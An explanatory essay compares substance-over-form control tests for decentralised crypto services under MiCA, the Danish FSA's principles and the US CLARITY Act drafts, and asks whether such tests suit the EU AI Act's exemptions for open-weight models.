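# Substance-over-form tests for decentralised crypto-assets, and whether they should decide the EU AI Act's exemptions for open-weight models

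## What "decentralised" and "open-weight" mean, and why an exemption can depend on them

A *decentralised* financial service runs without a company or person in charge of it. An *open-weight* AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. In the European Union, both terms can affect which rules a business has to follow. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1114* (2023), known as MiCA, covers markets in crypto-assets, which are digital tokens that represent value or rights. It does not apply to crypto services provided without any intermediary. The EU's AI Act lifts certain duties from developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence.

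Financial rules mostly work through an intermediary, such as a bank or a broker, that a supervisor can license and hold to account. Where nobody clearly runs a service, the supervisor may not know whom to hold to account. *Who to regulate?*, a European Central Bank staff paper by Born, Gati and colleagues (March 2026), examines this difficulty for four crypto services. The case for exempting open AI models is instead that outsiders can study, test and adapt what a developer has published. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), also raises the opposite possibility, that some open-weight models should face extra requirements, such as more rigorous testing before release. Where calling a product "decentralised" or "open-weight" reduces a business's obligations, the business has a reason to use the label.

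### A decentralised exchange, part by part

Suppose someone wants to swap ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, for tokens worth one US dollar each. On a conventional exchange, they would open an account with a company, hand over the ether and let the company arrange the trade. On a decentralised exchange such as Uniswap, they would trade with a program instead.

The program sits on a *blockchain*, a shared record of transactions. Many computers (nodes) each keep a copy and update it together. The nodes follow a consensus mechanism, a set of rules for agreeing which new entries are valid. On Bitcoin, a node's influence over that agreement grows with the computing power it supplies, and on Ethereum with the money its operator puts up as collateral. Entries are cryptographically linked, so nobody can alter an old one without the other nodes detecting it. *Principles for the assessment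 of decentralisation in the markets for crypto-assets*, issued in 2024 by Denmark's financial supervisor (the Danish FSA), treats this record as the bottom of three layers, with programs in the middle and the websites and apps that people see on top.

The programs in the middle are *smart contracts*, which are stored on the blockchain and run automatically when a user calls them. Despite the name, a smart contract need not be a contract in the legal sense. On Uniswap, smart contracts hold pools of two assets, which other users have deposited in return for a share of the trading fees. According to Uniswap's documentation, a trader deals directly with the pool, and each trade shifts the price. No employee sets the price or approves the trade. In the exchange's early versions, the two balances multiplied together must stay the same, ignoring fees. If a pool holds 100 ether and 200,000 dollar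 tokens, the product is 20 million. Someone who adds 1 ether can take out about 1,980 tokens, because 101 times 198,020 is roughly 20 million, and the next person to add 1 ether gets about 1,941.

Nobody can rewrite a smart contract of this kind once it is on Ethereum, but its developers can build in permissions beforehand that give somebody power over it. An *admin key* is a credential that lets its holder use these permissions to change the contract's settings, pause it or move its users to a replacement. In the Danish FSA's examples, the holder of a decentralised exchange's admin key can choose who may supply the pools and who may buy a given asset, or can replace the outside data source that the contracts take their prices from.

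Contracts with such keys hold large sums. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of how quantum computers might break the cryptography that protects crypto-assets, looks at the 500 Ethereum contracts with the most ether and finds about 2.5 million ether in those subject to an admin key. The count is rough because it relies on logs that record an upgrade or a change of owner or administrator, so it presumably still includes contracts whose owners later gave up the key for good.

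Where no single person keeps such powers, decisions are often made by vote instead. A protocol is the set of smart contracts that make up a service, and a *governance token* is a crypto-asset whose holders vote on how the protocol is run. A *decentralised autonomous organisation*, or DAO, is a group that makes decisions through governance tokens and smart contracts. In *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) compare the tokens to company shares, except that token holders vote on decisions themselves instead of leaving them to managers. Many protocols reach this arrangement gradually. According to *Concentration in Governance Control Across Decentralised Finance Protocols* (2025), they typically start under a "benevolent dictator" or a small council.

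Aragon's *UNI*, a profile of Uniswap's governance token, explains that holders vote on the blockchain and that a proposal that passes takes effect after a delay. Their powers are fairly limited. They may divert between 10% and 25% of the trading fees to an address of their choice, but neither they nor anyone else can pause the core contracts or reverse a trade. Holders of some other tokens can vote on central parts of the service, while the Danish FSA mentions tokens whose holders decide only such things as the service's name and logo.

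A few token holders can be in control even when every holder can vote. Using data from late 2022 and mid-2023, Born and colleagues found that the 100 largest addresses held over 80% of the governance tokens in the protocols they studied, including Uniswap. Some of these addresses belong to exchanges that hold tokens for customers, and others to the protocols' own treasuries, so the figure does not show how much 100 people held. Votes cast are a better measure of control. Pahari and colleagues cite earlier work on Compound, a lending protocol, in which three voters on average had a majority of the votes cast.

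The last part is the *user interface*, the website or app through which most people trade. Anyone can call the smart contracts directly, but that takes programming skill. Uniswap Labs, a company, offers a web app and a wallet for reaching the exchange, and has charged no fee of its own for using them since 27 December 2025. If the company closed its app, the contracts would keep running and somebody else could build another app. So the question of who runs Uniswap has different answers for the app, the fees and the trading rules.

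### Model weights and who can run them

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, such as drafting a letter or writing code. During training, the developer's computers adjust a huge set of numbers, called the model's *weights* or parameters, until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but the result is a set of files, and anyone with those files and powerful enough hardware can run the model.

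A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and let people use the model remotely. The user types into a chat app, or another company's software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and only the answer comes back. This lets the developer monitor use, refuse a customer, and change or withdraw the model. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) through the API without giving them the weights.

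When users download a model instead, they run it on their own or rented machines, and the developer no longer sees what happens. They can fine-tune the model, and even train away its safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a shift of control from the original developer to the people downstream. It stresses that the shift goes one way, since a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. A hosting site can stop casual users by taking down its copy, but it cannot remove the copies that people have already made. The developer can release a repaired version, but users may not install it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise counts resistance to control by a single developer among the features of open-weight models.

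The largest models need so much computing power and expertise that many people who may download them could not run them, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk of misuse of the most advanced models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Open-weight models still account for over half of the foundation models (large models that others build on) on the market, according to the OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, which draws on data from April 2025.

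People often call all such models "open source", but the term is wrong for most of them. Open-source software usually comes with its source code and a licence that puts few conditions on using or modifying it. For an AI model, the equivalent would include the training code and training data, which most developers of open-weight models withhold. Bengio and colleagues give Meta's Llama models as an example. Anyone who accepts the terms can download the weights and the code needed to run them, but Meta withholds the training code, and the licence is restrictive. BLOOM, a model from the BigScience research project, is more open, with weights, data and code all available but some limits on use. The most open models have everything published and no limits on use. Tse and colleagues also treat openness as a matter of degree, and note that it has no single agreed definition.

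### Substance over form

*Substance over form* is the principle of judging a thing by how it works, whatever its label or legal form. Accountants apply it when, for example, a company raises money by selling "preference shares" that it promises to buy back for cash in five years. Shares normally make their holders part-owners, but this company owes its holders cash on a fixed date, much as a borrower does. *IAS 32 Financial Instruments* (2026), an international accounting standard from the IFRS Foundation, bases the classification on whether the company has an obligation to deliver cash or another financial asset. Because this company has one, it records the shares as debt.

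If the company could buy the shares back but didn't have to, they would count as equity (ownership). IFRS Community's *Financial Liabilities vs Equity (IAS 32)*, a commentary on the standard, adds that the company's intentions and past practice make no difference. "Substance" under IAS 32 therefore means the obligations in the contract, and excludes much that an economist might want to include. Anyone who writes a substance-based rule still has to choose which facts count.

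The European Union wrote the substance-over-form principle into recital 11 of MiCA, one of the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles and explain what the lawmakers intended. The recital addresses a narrow case. MiCA does not cover crypto-assets that are unique and not interchangeable, such as a single piece of digital art, so an issuer might try to avoid the rules by giving each of 10,000 near-identical tokens its own number. According to the recital, a unique identifier is not enough to make a token unique, and a large series is a sign that the tokens are interchangeable. Authorities "should adopt a substance over form approach", in which "the features of the crypto-asset in question determine the classification", not the issuer's designation. Recital 9 states a related principle for EU financial law, "same activities, same risks, same rules".

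Recital 11 concerns the classification of assets and does not mention services described as decentralised. But the Danish FSA also assesses those services by how they work in practice.

### Openness and control are separate properties

Whether something is open is a separate question from whether its maker or owner controls it. Uniswap's second version is open and largely free of its maker's control. Its code has a standard open-source licence, anyone may trade on it, and apart from the vote on fees, nobody can change how it works.

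USDC and USDT, two widely used dollar tokens, are open in the sense that anyone with a crypto wallet can hold them and send them across a public blockchain, and anyone can write smart contracts that use them. Yet *Crypto-asset Taxonomy for Investors and Regulators* (Zhang, Ibañez and Xu, 2026) classes both as centralised, a category for assets where a single entity or a close-knit group controls governance, the creation of new tokens or their redemption.

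Anthropic's Claude is closed and controlled. The company keeps the weights, and customers use the model through an app or an API under the company's terms.

A system can also be closed without having a single controller. Suppose several banks share a private ledger, each running its own nodes, and admit no one else. Outsiders cannot use or inspect the ledger, but no one bank controls it. Counting nodes is a poor way to tell whether control is divided because, as the Danish FSA points out, one company can run nodes in many places and control them all. Independent banks may also act as one body if their agreement binds them closely enough.

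An exemption can depend on either property. Under an *openness test*, it depends on what a developer has published and what others may do with it. Under a *control test*, it depends on whether an identifiable person or group can direct the service or system. Should a control test, like those financial regulators apply to crypto services, decide which AI models get the AI Act's open-source exemption, or would a different test better fit that exemption's purpose?

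## The EU's exclusion for fully decentralised services and Denmark's test for it

Under recital 22 of MiCA, crypto services provided "in a fully decentralised manner without any intermediary" fall outside the regulation. MiCA does not define "fully decentralised", and the Danish FSA found no clear definition in other legislation.

The sentences around the phrase narrow the exclusion. MiCA applies to anyone who performs, provides or controls a crypto service, directly or indirectly, even when part of the service is decentralised. A company therefore cannot avoid the regulation by automating most of its business. The recital also treats tokens and services separately. Bitcoin has no identifiable issuer, so nobody has to meet MiCA's issuer requirements for it, but a company that exchanges bitcoin for its customers still needs a licence.

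The exclusion appears in recital 22 of MiCA, and the list of exclusions in Article 2 does not mention decentralised services. Recitals help courts interpret the articles of an EU regulation but are not themselves binding. The safest reading is that recital 22 follows from the articles, which impose duties on persons who provide services, so that nobody has those duties where no such person exists. A more generous reading would excuse a person who does provide a service, as long as the service is decentralised enough.

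The Danish FSA's method fits the first reading, because it starts by looking for such a person. The regulator notes that MiFID II, the EU's main law on trading in shares and other financial instruments, has no equivalent of recital 22 for decentralised marketplaces. If the recital only states a consequence, its absence from MiFID II should change little, but the regulator leaves this open.

### Finding someone who can owe the duties

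The Danish FSA formed a working group on decentralised finance (DeFi) in 2022 and published its principles in June 2024, half a year before MiCA's rules for service providers took effect. A business that uses the principles first checks that MiCA covers its activity. A token that counts as a share, for instance, comes under other laws. The business must then establish whether any legal entity, meaning a person or organisation that can hold rights and duties, provides the service.

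The regulator reasons from contract law. A financial service rests on an agreement between a provider and a recipient, and only legal entities can make agreements. A smart contract has no will of its own and cannot make promises, but the person behind it can do so without signing a document, because making a service freely available to the public may count as declaring a willingness to be bound.

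But the regulator reasons that someone can have duties in connection with a service only if they control it, so a test that starts with contract law becomes a test of control. This seems to be because a duty is useless unless the person who has it can carry it out. For example, a developer who has given up every power over an exchange cannot suspend trading in a token, even if the law requires it.

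A service can then fall outside MiCA in either of two ways. It can be technically decentralised, meaning that it consists entirely of smart contracts that no legal entity controls. If someone can still alter the contracts, the service can be decentralised in its governance, provided that no legal entity controls the decisions. So a service with an admin key can still fall outside MiCA, because a large and loosely connected body of voters might hold the power to use the key.

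### Control through the code and the ledger

A technically decentralised service has to run by itself, as Uniswap's contracts do. The Danish FSA contrasts this with two products that do not count as self-executing, both from its regulatory sandbox, where firms test new technology under supervision. The first was a digital instrument with programmed conditions for transferring an asset. It could not carry out a transfer on its own, and a person might have to authorise and start it. The second used the Algorand blockchain and let someone sign a transaction in advance and give another person a key to trigger it later. The regulator also thinks investment advice and discretionary portfolio management cannot pass the test, because they require human judgement or contact with the customer.

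Even a self-executing contract may have what the Danish FSA calls editing access, the permissions attached to an admin key. The test depends on what those permissions allow the holder to change. Power over who may trade or where prices come from affects the regulated activity itself and suggests that someone controls the service, while power over something peripheral counts for little. The FSA treats decentralisation as a matter of degree, decreasing as control increases. But a business either needs a licence or does not, and the principles don't say how much control makes one necessary.

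The Danish FSA also looks for permanent privileges in the code. Its example is a decentralised exchange that pays a fee on every trade to particular addresses, which might belong to people who helped to develop it. Such a fee could help a supervisor identify a person, but it is weaker evidence that the person controls anything, because someone who receives a fixed fee may be unable to change the fee, the prices or the trading rules. The regulator therefore asks whether the privileges amount to control.

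Even if nobody can edit a service's contracts, they might sit on a ledger run by one company, which might be able to reverse transactions, choose which contracts developers may add or decide which users can reach them. No company has this control over Ethereum, where a new contract only has to meet the network's technical format. On an open ledger, though, participants appear under pseudonyms and one person may use several, so decision-making power can be more concentrated than it looks. Running a node is not itself a regulated activity, and sole control of a ledger does not make a company responsible for every service on it. The regulator would still have to work out who controls the service in question.

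### Control through votes and committees

If someone can change the contracts, the Danish FSA looks at how the people involved make decisions. They may form a legal entity without having formally set one up. Under Danish law, a general partnership rests on an agreement between two or more people to do business jointly, and whether one exists depends partly on how the arrangement looks to outsiders. A partnership does not need a board, so a DAO without directors can be one. The regulator cites a US ruling that treated Ooki DAO, the group behind a trading service, as a partnership. People who interact but have no organisation beyond those dealings probably do not form a legal entity.

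The regulator then examines the governance tokens. Tokens that let their holders decide who may use the service, or that pay them a share of the profits, resemble an owner's stake in a company. The regulator also considers how people got their tokens. Some buy them in a public sale, while others receive them unasked, as a reward for using the service or in an "airdrop", a free distribution that serves as marketing. The principles do not explain why this is relevant, but a plausible reason is that a partnership rests on agreement, and people who receive tokens unasked have not agreed to anything.

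Even if the group is not a legal entity, one of its members may control the service. The Danish FSA's example is a single person who holds over 50% of the governance tokens, but a much smaller holding can also give control. Suppose a protocol has issued 1 million tokens and one investor holds 200,000 of them. If holders of only 350,000 tokens vote, the investor has 57% of the votes cast and decides the outcome.

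Small groups are harder to assess. The principles extend to power "in the hands of a few individuals" but give no number. On Compound, where three voters on average had a majority of the votes cast, a supervisor would have to decide whether the three acted together or merely tended to agree. A group with a common goal might count as one body. It is harder to hold three strangers to a shared duty because they vote the same way, and different people may make up the majority at the next vote.

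People who own no tokens can also have control. A DAO may hire managers or set up a committee because some decisions cannot wait for a vote, and it may pay them in crypto-assets. The regulator considers that such a body can have powers much like a company's executive board. A committee with full discretion over who may supply the pools on a decentralised exchange may control the exchange and have to meet MiCA's obligations itself, but a committee that handles only secondary matters does neither.

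### A company that runs only the app

In an example the Danish FSA works through at length, a limited company offers an interface for trading on a decentralised exchange. The exchange gets its liquidity from automated market makers, which are pools that, like Uniswap's, set prices by formula. Nobody controls the exchange or the pools, and the company controls only the interface.

The company still needs a licence because its software turns the user's requested trade into an order on the exchange. Since the company controls that software, it also has an agreement with the user about placing orders. Under MiCA, this counts as executing orders on behalf of clients. The regulator compares it to a bank buying a share on the Nasdaq Nordic exchange for a customer who ordered it through online banking.

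The company does not need the licence for operating a trading platform, because it does not control the smart contracts that make up the exchange. On these facts, it also does not need the licence for exchanging crypto-assets, which is meant for firms that trade with customers from their own holdings.

The answer may change with the design of the exchange. If the interface passes an order directly to an automated market maker, or to a fixed set of them, the company looks more like a broker that forwards a customer's order to a bank, which then sells from its own stock. The company would then generally need a licence for receiving and transmitting orders. An app for Uniswap might well fall into this category, because Uniswap's traders deal directly with a pool. In either case, the company is responsible only for the activity it controls.

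The example depends on the company offering the interface as a service. If users control the software, the regulator calls it a private interface, even when somebody else wrote it, and MiCA generally does not cover it. So a company that hosts a trading app may need a licence, while a programmer who publishes the same app for people to run on their own computers may not. An AI developer can do both with one model by publishing the weights and selling API access.

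### Plans to decentralise later

Many founders plan to give up control of a protocol gradually, but the Danish FSA judges a service as it stands when it becomes available to the public. A company that still controls its exchange at launch therefore needs a licence from that day, however detailed its plan for handing over control.

If the plan succeeds, the duty to hold a licence ends, because no legal entity remains to hold it. The company may have dissolved or otherwise lost control of the service. Customers might see the same website and prices as the day before, but they would no longer have the protections that came with the licence.

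Businesses have to assess for themselves whether they are fully decentralised. One that gets this wrong may be providing an unlawful service, although the regulator is willing to discuss particular cases. The Danish FSA describes its principles as a baseline, not a complete list, and its final decision always depends on the facts of the service. The test is therefore difficult to evade by arranging the paperwork, but its result is also hard to predict. MiCA applies across the EU, but these principles are only Danish, and another country's supervisor could read the same recital differently.

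### The Commission's review of MiCA

Article 142 of MiCA required the European Commission to report by the end of 2024 on matters that the regulation had left out, including DeFi. The European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) contributed a joint report, which also covered crypto lending, borrowing and staking (locking up crypto-assets in return for a reward). In its announcement of 16 January 2025, the EBA (2025) described DeFi as a niche, with crypto-assets deposited in DeFi protocols making up 4% of the value of all crypto-assets worldwide. Use in the EU was above the global average.

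The 4% share measures only deposits, so it may understate how much the exclusion matters. In a later report, the EBA found that stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a steady value, play a central role in DeFi trading and lending. Some of them are e-money tokens, which track an official currency and whose issuers MiCA regulates. So a token issued by a supervised company can serve as collateral for a loan that no supervised company makes. The EBA pointed to risks for consumers and to regulatory arbitrage, which means moving business to wherever the rules are lightest.

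On 20 May 2026 the Commission opened two consultations on MiCA. One was for the wider public and the other for the industry and public authorities, according to *Targeted consultation on the review of Regulation on the market in crypto-assets*, a note from Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV. The second was partly meant to inform the Article 142 report, which is to come with a legislative proposal "where appropriate". Its subjects include DeFi, lending and staking, according to PwC Legal's *The road to MiCAR 2.0* (2026). On 29 June the Commission extended the deadline for responses from 31 August to 30 September, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission extends deadline for responding to its MiCA review consultation* (2026).

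According to Linklaters' *MiCA review asks whether EU’s crypto regime is fit for the future*, the Commission does not suggest changing the exclusion and only asks which factors show how decentralised a service is. A list of factors could still narrow the exclusion without changing its wording. Völkel and Petz, in *Testing the Boundaries of MiCA’s DeFi Exemption*, think future rules may depend less on whether a protocol is presented as decentralised and more on whether identifiable people keep control of it.

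The Commission proposed six factors, which Völkel and Petz set out. The first three each have a counterpart in the Danish principles.

| Factor in the Commission's consultation | Nearest question in the Danish principles |
|---|---|
| An identifiable intermediary exists | Does a legal entity provide the service? |
| An identifiable person controls key functions of the protocol | Who has editing access, and does a committee run the service? |
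| A few people hold most of the governance power over key functions | Who holds the governance tokens, and what can they decide? |
| Someone has custody or control of users' assets | No separate question |
| The protocol's code is closed-source | No separate question |
| An identifiable person or entity markets the protocol | No separate question |

Custody fits the idea of control, because someone who holds other people's assets can usually refuse to return them. Marketing fits it less well, because a company might advertise an exchange that has published code, thousands of independent voters and no admin key. A supervisor could contact that company, but the company may be unable to change anything about the exchange.

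Beyond the six factors, Völkel and Petz mention treasuries, token allocations and fee switches (settings that divert part of the trading fees) as possible financial signs that identifiable people still have influence. The caution about the Danish example of a permanent fee applies here too, because someone who can turn a fee on or off has some power over a protocol, but someone who only receives it may have none.

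### Closed code as a sign of control

Closed-source code differs from the other five factors because it concerns what a developer has published. If the source code is private, it is harder for outsiders to find out whether an admin key exists. Users also depend more on the developer to find and fix faults, and a rival group cannot easily launch its own copy. A supervisor therefore has grounds to suspect that somebody is still in charge.

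They are only grounds for suspicion. A closed-source contract might have no admin key, and specialists can partly decode the compiled version of every contract that Ethereum stores. Publishing the code also doesn't remove an admin key. A company could publish all the code for an exchange that it can pause at will, and users would then know that the company has this power.

So the consultation treats openness as evidence in a test of control. Published code makes a claim of decentralisation easier to check, but it would not be enough on its own to qualify a service for the exclusion. Under the AI Act, however, publication is one of the conditions for the exemptions.

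### Duties for firms that give access, and certificates for code

Some protocols will pass any reasonable control test. The Commission asked whether it should regulate these indirectly, through the licensed crypto firms that connect customers to them. Völkel and Petz list the options. Firms might have to investigate a protocol before connecting anyone to it and warn customers of the risks. They might be liable for certain incidents, or have to cut off protocols linked to crime. Public or private bodies might draw up lists of approved and banned protocols. The most severe option would stop firms from connecting customers to decentralised applications.

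These ideas go further than the Danish example, in which the company with the app needs a licence for its own part in the trade but is not responsible for the exchange behind it. Under the liability option, the same company might have to compensate customers for a fault in smart contracts that it neither wrote nor controls. The argument for this is that the company chose to connect people to the exchange and can disconnect them, which gives it control over access, though not over the protocol. The drawback is that a cautious firm might connect customers to only a few large protocols, while people with the skill to call the contracts directly would not be limited in this way.

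The consultation also raised the idea of certifying DeFi protocols. As Völkel and Petz describe it, a certifier would verify that an application handles smart-contract weaknesses and other operational risks well, and that it performs as advertised. The Commission asked whether certification should cover DeFi broadly or only some services, whether it should be compulsory for certain protocols, and whether licensed firms should be free to connect customers to uncertified protocols.

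Certification tests whether a protocol works safely, regardless of who controls it or what its developers have published, so a protocol that nobody controls could pass. Contracts that nobody can alter might even suit certification best, because their code stays as the certifier examined it, whereas an upgrade could immediately make a certificate out of date. But if the certifier found a serious fault in an unalterable contract, nobody could repair it, and the only remedy would be to steer users elsewhere.

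Someone also has to apply for the certificate. Völkel and Petz see this as an advantage, because developers or voters might come forward voluntarily and give regulators a person to deal with. But an identifiable person with influence over a protocol is also a reason to bring that protocol within MiCA. Unless the law made clear that applying would not count against a protocol, its developers might do better not to apply.

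The consultation closed on 30 September 2026, and recital 22 remains unchanged. On 26 November, *EBA urges EU to regulate crypto access to DeFi lending* (Jones, 2026) reported that the EBA was asking the Commission to close a gap in the rules for firms that connect customers with decentralised lending.

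## The United States' attempt to write a control test into statute

MiCA does not define "fully decentralised", but the United States Congress has tried to define decentralisation through a list of conditions and a voting threshold. In July 2025 the House of Representatives passed the CLARITY Act, under which a blockchain counts as "mature" if nobody controls it. A blockchain would normally fail this test if one holder controlled 20% of the votes. The bill has since stalled in the Senate, where a committee rewrote the test.

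### Orange groves and the efforts of others

A company that sells securities to the American public must normally register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and publish information about its business. Securities include shares, bonds and "investment contracts". The Supreme Court set out the test for an investment contract in the *Howey* case of 1946, which concerned orange groves in Florida. Williams, Koonce and Noyes (2018) see some irony in the case's importance for crypto in *A Moment of Clarity for the SEC's Regulation of Cryptocurrencies*. The Howey company sold people strips of a grove, and a sister company tended the trees and shared out the proceeds. The buyers owned land on paper, but the Court looked at the economic reality, which was that they had put money into a common enterprise and expected to profit from the efforts of others.

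Courts have since relaxed the test a little. The profit no longer has to come solely from other people's efforts, as SEC commissioner Hester Peirce explains in *How We Howey* (2019). She also cites the SEC's 2017 report on The DAO, an early crypto investment group. The SEC found that The DAO's tokens were securities even though the group was unincorporated.

Decentralisation matters under *Howey* because it affects whether anyone has inside knowledge to disclose. If a token's price depends on a founder's work, the founder knows things that buyers don't, and compulsory disclosure narrows that gap. There may be no such insider when the price doesn't depend on any particular person's work.

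William Hinman, who then ran the SEC division that oversees company disclosures, applied this reasoning to crypto in a speech on 14 June 2018. According to IAS Plus' *Digital Asset Transactions* (2018), he thought an asset first sold as a security could later be sold as something else if the network had become "sufficiently decentralized". In a passage quoted by the law firm Goodwin (2018), he explained that buyers would then no longer reasonably expect a person or group to do the essential managerial work. Hinman considered that sales of ether were no longer securities transactions, and ether's price jumped by about 10%, according to Jim Hamilton's blog (2018). However, he was giving only his personal views, as McDermott Will & Emery's *SEC Director Makes Groundbreaking Speech about Blockchain Token Sales* points out.

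Hinman offered two incomplete sets of factors for judging a token. Diar's *Sufficiently Decentralized HoweyCoins* (2018) criticised his checklist for raising more questions than it answered. Angela Walch, a law professor, made a more basic objection in *Deconstructing "Decentralization"* (2019). She argued that legal conclusions cannot rest on the word "decentralization" because people use it for how many computers run a network, how its software gets written and a hope about how power is spread. She added that the word can also hide the people who have power. Her examples came from Bitcoin and Ethereum, the two networks Hinman had cleared. In September 2018, a few Bitcoin developers learned of a bug that could have let someone create coins from nothing, and they arranged a fix before telling the public how serious it was. Some of Ethereum's leading developers had also held private meetings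 about its future.

Coin Center, a group that campaigns on crypto policy, took the opposite view. Its paper *What could "decentralization" mean in the context of the law?* argues that courts could apply a standard of decentralisation more easily than one based on a token's "utility" or "function". Whether that is right depends on how detailed the standard is. Walch's objection is strongest against a law that uses the word "decentralised" without defining it, and the House bill replaces the word with a list of conditions.

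### Seven conditions for a mature blockchain

The U.S. House of Representatives' *CLARITY Act of 2025* (2025) defines a mature blockchain system as one that is not controlled by any person or group of persons under common control. A system counts as mature if it meets all seven of the bill's conditions. "Blockchain system" covers smart-contract applications as well as whole blockchains, so an exchange like Uniswap could apply.

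| Condition | What the system must show |
|---|---|
| System value | The token's value comes substantially from use of the system. If the issuer published a plan for how the token would gain value, the work is substantially complete. |
| Functional system | People can use it for its intended activities, such as making transactions, running software or operating nodes. |
| Open system | The code is open source, and nobody can unilaterally shut outsiders out. |
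| Programmatic system | It runs solely on transparent rules set in advance in its code. |
| Governance | No person or group under common control can unilaterally change how it works, or direct 20% or more of the outstanding votes. |
| Impartiality | No person or group under common control has special privileges over how it works, except for repairs and security fixes that a decentralised vote has approved. |
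| Distributed ownership | No issuer or insider owns 20% or more of the tokens. |

Insiders include founders, senior employees, advisers and people who obtained a sizeable stake from the issuer. The threshold for "related persons" is 1% of the tokens, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comparative Print* (2025).

Someone with an admin key that can rewrite the contracts at will would fail the governance condition even if they owned no tokens. A DAO with the same power would not, because the bill does not count a decentralised governance system as a person or a group under common control. Under the Danish principles, however, the DAO might be a partnership and have a provider's duties.

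Open-source code is compulsory here, whereas in the European Commission's consultation closed code is only one sign of control.

The Bitcoin developers in Walch's example would probably not count against Bitcoin under this list. They could not force anyone to install their fix, so they had influence but no "unilateral authority". The bill's test is more precise partly because it leaves out influence.

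Once a blockchain matured, its issuer would no longer have to file most of its regular reports to the SEC, and insiders could sell their tokens more freely. Some relief would start earlier. The Congressional Research Service's *Crypto Legislation* explains that parts of the bill apply to blockchains whose issuers only intend them to mature. The Danish FSA, by contrast, does not grant relief based on an issuer's plans.

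The SEC could write rules creating alternatives to the seven conditions for showing that nobody controls a system, but it could not add an eighth condition to the list.

### Certification by silence

An issuer, an insider, a DAO or a registered crypto exchange could certify to the SEC that a system is mature. If the SEC did not reject the claim within 60 days, the system would count as mature. The SEC could extend this period once, by up to 120 days, if the filer's explanation was inadequate or the case raised new or complex issues.

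After a rejection, nobody could certify the same system again for 90 days. The applicant would have 60 days to appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington, which would decide the question without deferring to the SEC.

This means that under the House bill a weak claim could succeed because the SEC lacked the staff to challenge it before the deadline. In Denmark, a business's own assessment never becomes settled just because a deadline has passed. The bill's section on maturity also has no procedure for withdrawing a certificate. A holder might sell down to 19% before the filing and buy the tokens back a year later, and the SEC would need to address this in its own rules, if it could.

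### A founder with 12% and a company with 11%

Suppose a network has issued 1 billion tokens with one vote each. Its founder holds 120 million of them, or 12%, and a company that helps develop the network holds 110 million, or 11%. Each share alone is well under 20%.

But the founder owns 60% of the company's shares and chooses its directors. US securities rules define control as the power to direct someone's management and policies, through shares, a contract or other means. The founder has that power over the company, so the two are under common control and their votes are counted together. Their combined 230 million votes are 23% of the total, so the network fails the governance condition. It would probably fail on ownership too, since someone who controls a company normally counts as a beneficial owner of what the company holds.

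To pass, the pair could sell tokens. They would need to sell more than 30 million, because a holding of exactly 20% also fails.

The founder and the company could also keep all their tokens and separate from each other. Suppose the founder sells most of the company's shares to former colleagues and gives up the right to choose directors. The company now makes its own decisions, so the two holdings are again counted separately, at 12% and 11%. An investment fund that backed the project early holds another 10%, and a foundation that pays for development holds 9%. Together, these four holders have 42% of the votes. They know one another, they all gain when the token's price rises, and they nearly always vote the same way. If holders of 60% of the tokens vote, the four cast 70% of the votes. Yet the network passes the governance condition, because none of the four can direct another's vote.

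Even a written agreement to vote together might not change the result. The bill's general definition of a decentralised governance system treats participants as separate people unless they are under common control or have agreed "to act in concert", but the 20% voting limit mentions only common control. The SEC could argue that allies with an agreement have pooled their authority, though it would have little basis for that argument without one. The allies could reply that Congress used the wider phrase in the general definition and left it out of the voting limit.

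The network might fail the ownership condition because of the four holders, depending on how a court read it. No issuer or insider may own 20% or more "in the aggregate". If that means adding up each insider's own holdings, the largest total is 12% and the network passes. It fails if the holdings of all insiders are added together, since the total could then be 42%. A network that already existed when the bill became law could instead meet the ownership condition by having outsiders hold at least half the tokens, provided it met the other six conditions before that date. With 58% of its tokens in other hands, this network would meet that ownership requirement on either reading.

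The bill also counts outstanding votes rather than votes cast, so a single holder just under the limit could still decide the outcome whenever turnout is low.

A founder can calculate whether they meet a fixed percentage, but can also plan around it. The Danish phrase about power in the hands of "a few individuals" sets no number. It might cover the four allies, but it gives an honest founder much less idea of when they have sold enough.

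### From "common control" to "coordinated control"

The Senate Banking Committee published its own version in May 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Senate Banking Committee Advances Crypto Market Structure Bill* (2026), this version uses concepts that do not appear in the House bill. A "network token" gets its value from the use of a blockchain and is not a security. An "ancillary asset" is a network token whose value depends on the managerial efforts of the person who launched it or people connected with them, and the launch team must regularly publish disclosures about it.

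Hinman had treated two questions as one, whether anyone is in charge and whether buyers depend on anyone's work. The answers can differ, since people may buy a token mainly because of a programmer who has no tokens and no admin key, and a passive investor with most of the votes may contribute nothing. The Senate Banking Committee's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* (2026) separates the questions and puts control first. A team cannot claim that its managerial efforts are complete, and so stop making disclosures, until "coordinated control" of the system has ended. Cohen, Enzer and Chen (2026) report in *How Crypto Firms Can Prep As Clarity Act Inches Toward Law* that the January draft included this only as a non-binding statement of opinion. They expect the change to make things harder for founders who keep real power.

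The January draft used "common control" both for this test and for whether one person or company is affiliated with another, which is the question about the founder and the company in the example. The crypto investment firm Galaxy (2026) explains that the committee renamed the test because "common control" has long been the term for affiliation. The May draft kept that term for affiliation and used "coordinated control" for whether somebody runs the blockchain.

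The separation avoids some confusion. If a court decided in a dispute between two ordinary companies that a 30% shareholder had control, nobody could assume that the same figure settled the status of a blockchain. But the draft gave the new phrase no fixed meaning. It told the SEC to define it by rule, after considering five signs:

- The code is not freely and publicly available.
- Someone can block users or has built-in privileges.
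- One person, or a group under common control, has more than 49% of the tokens or votes.
- The system cannot yet run by itself, and someone can change its rules unilaterally.
- The mechanisms meant to give the token its value do not work yet.

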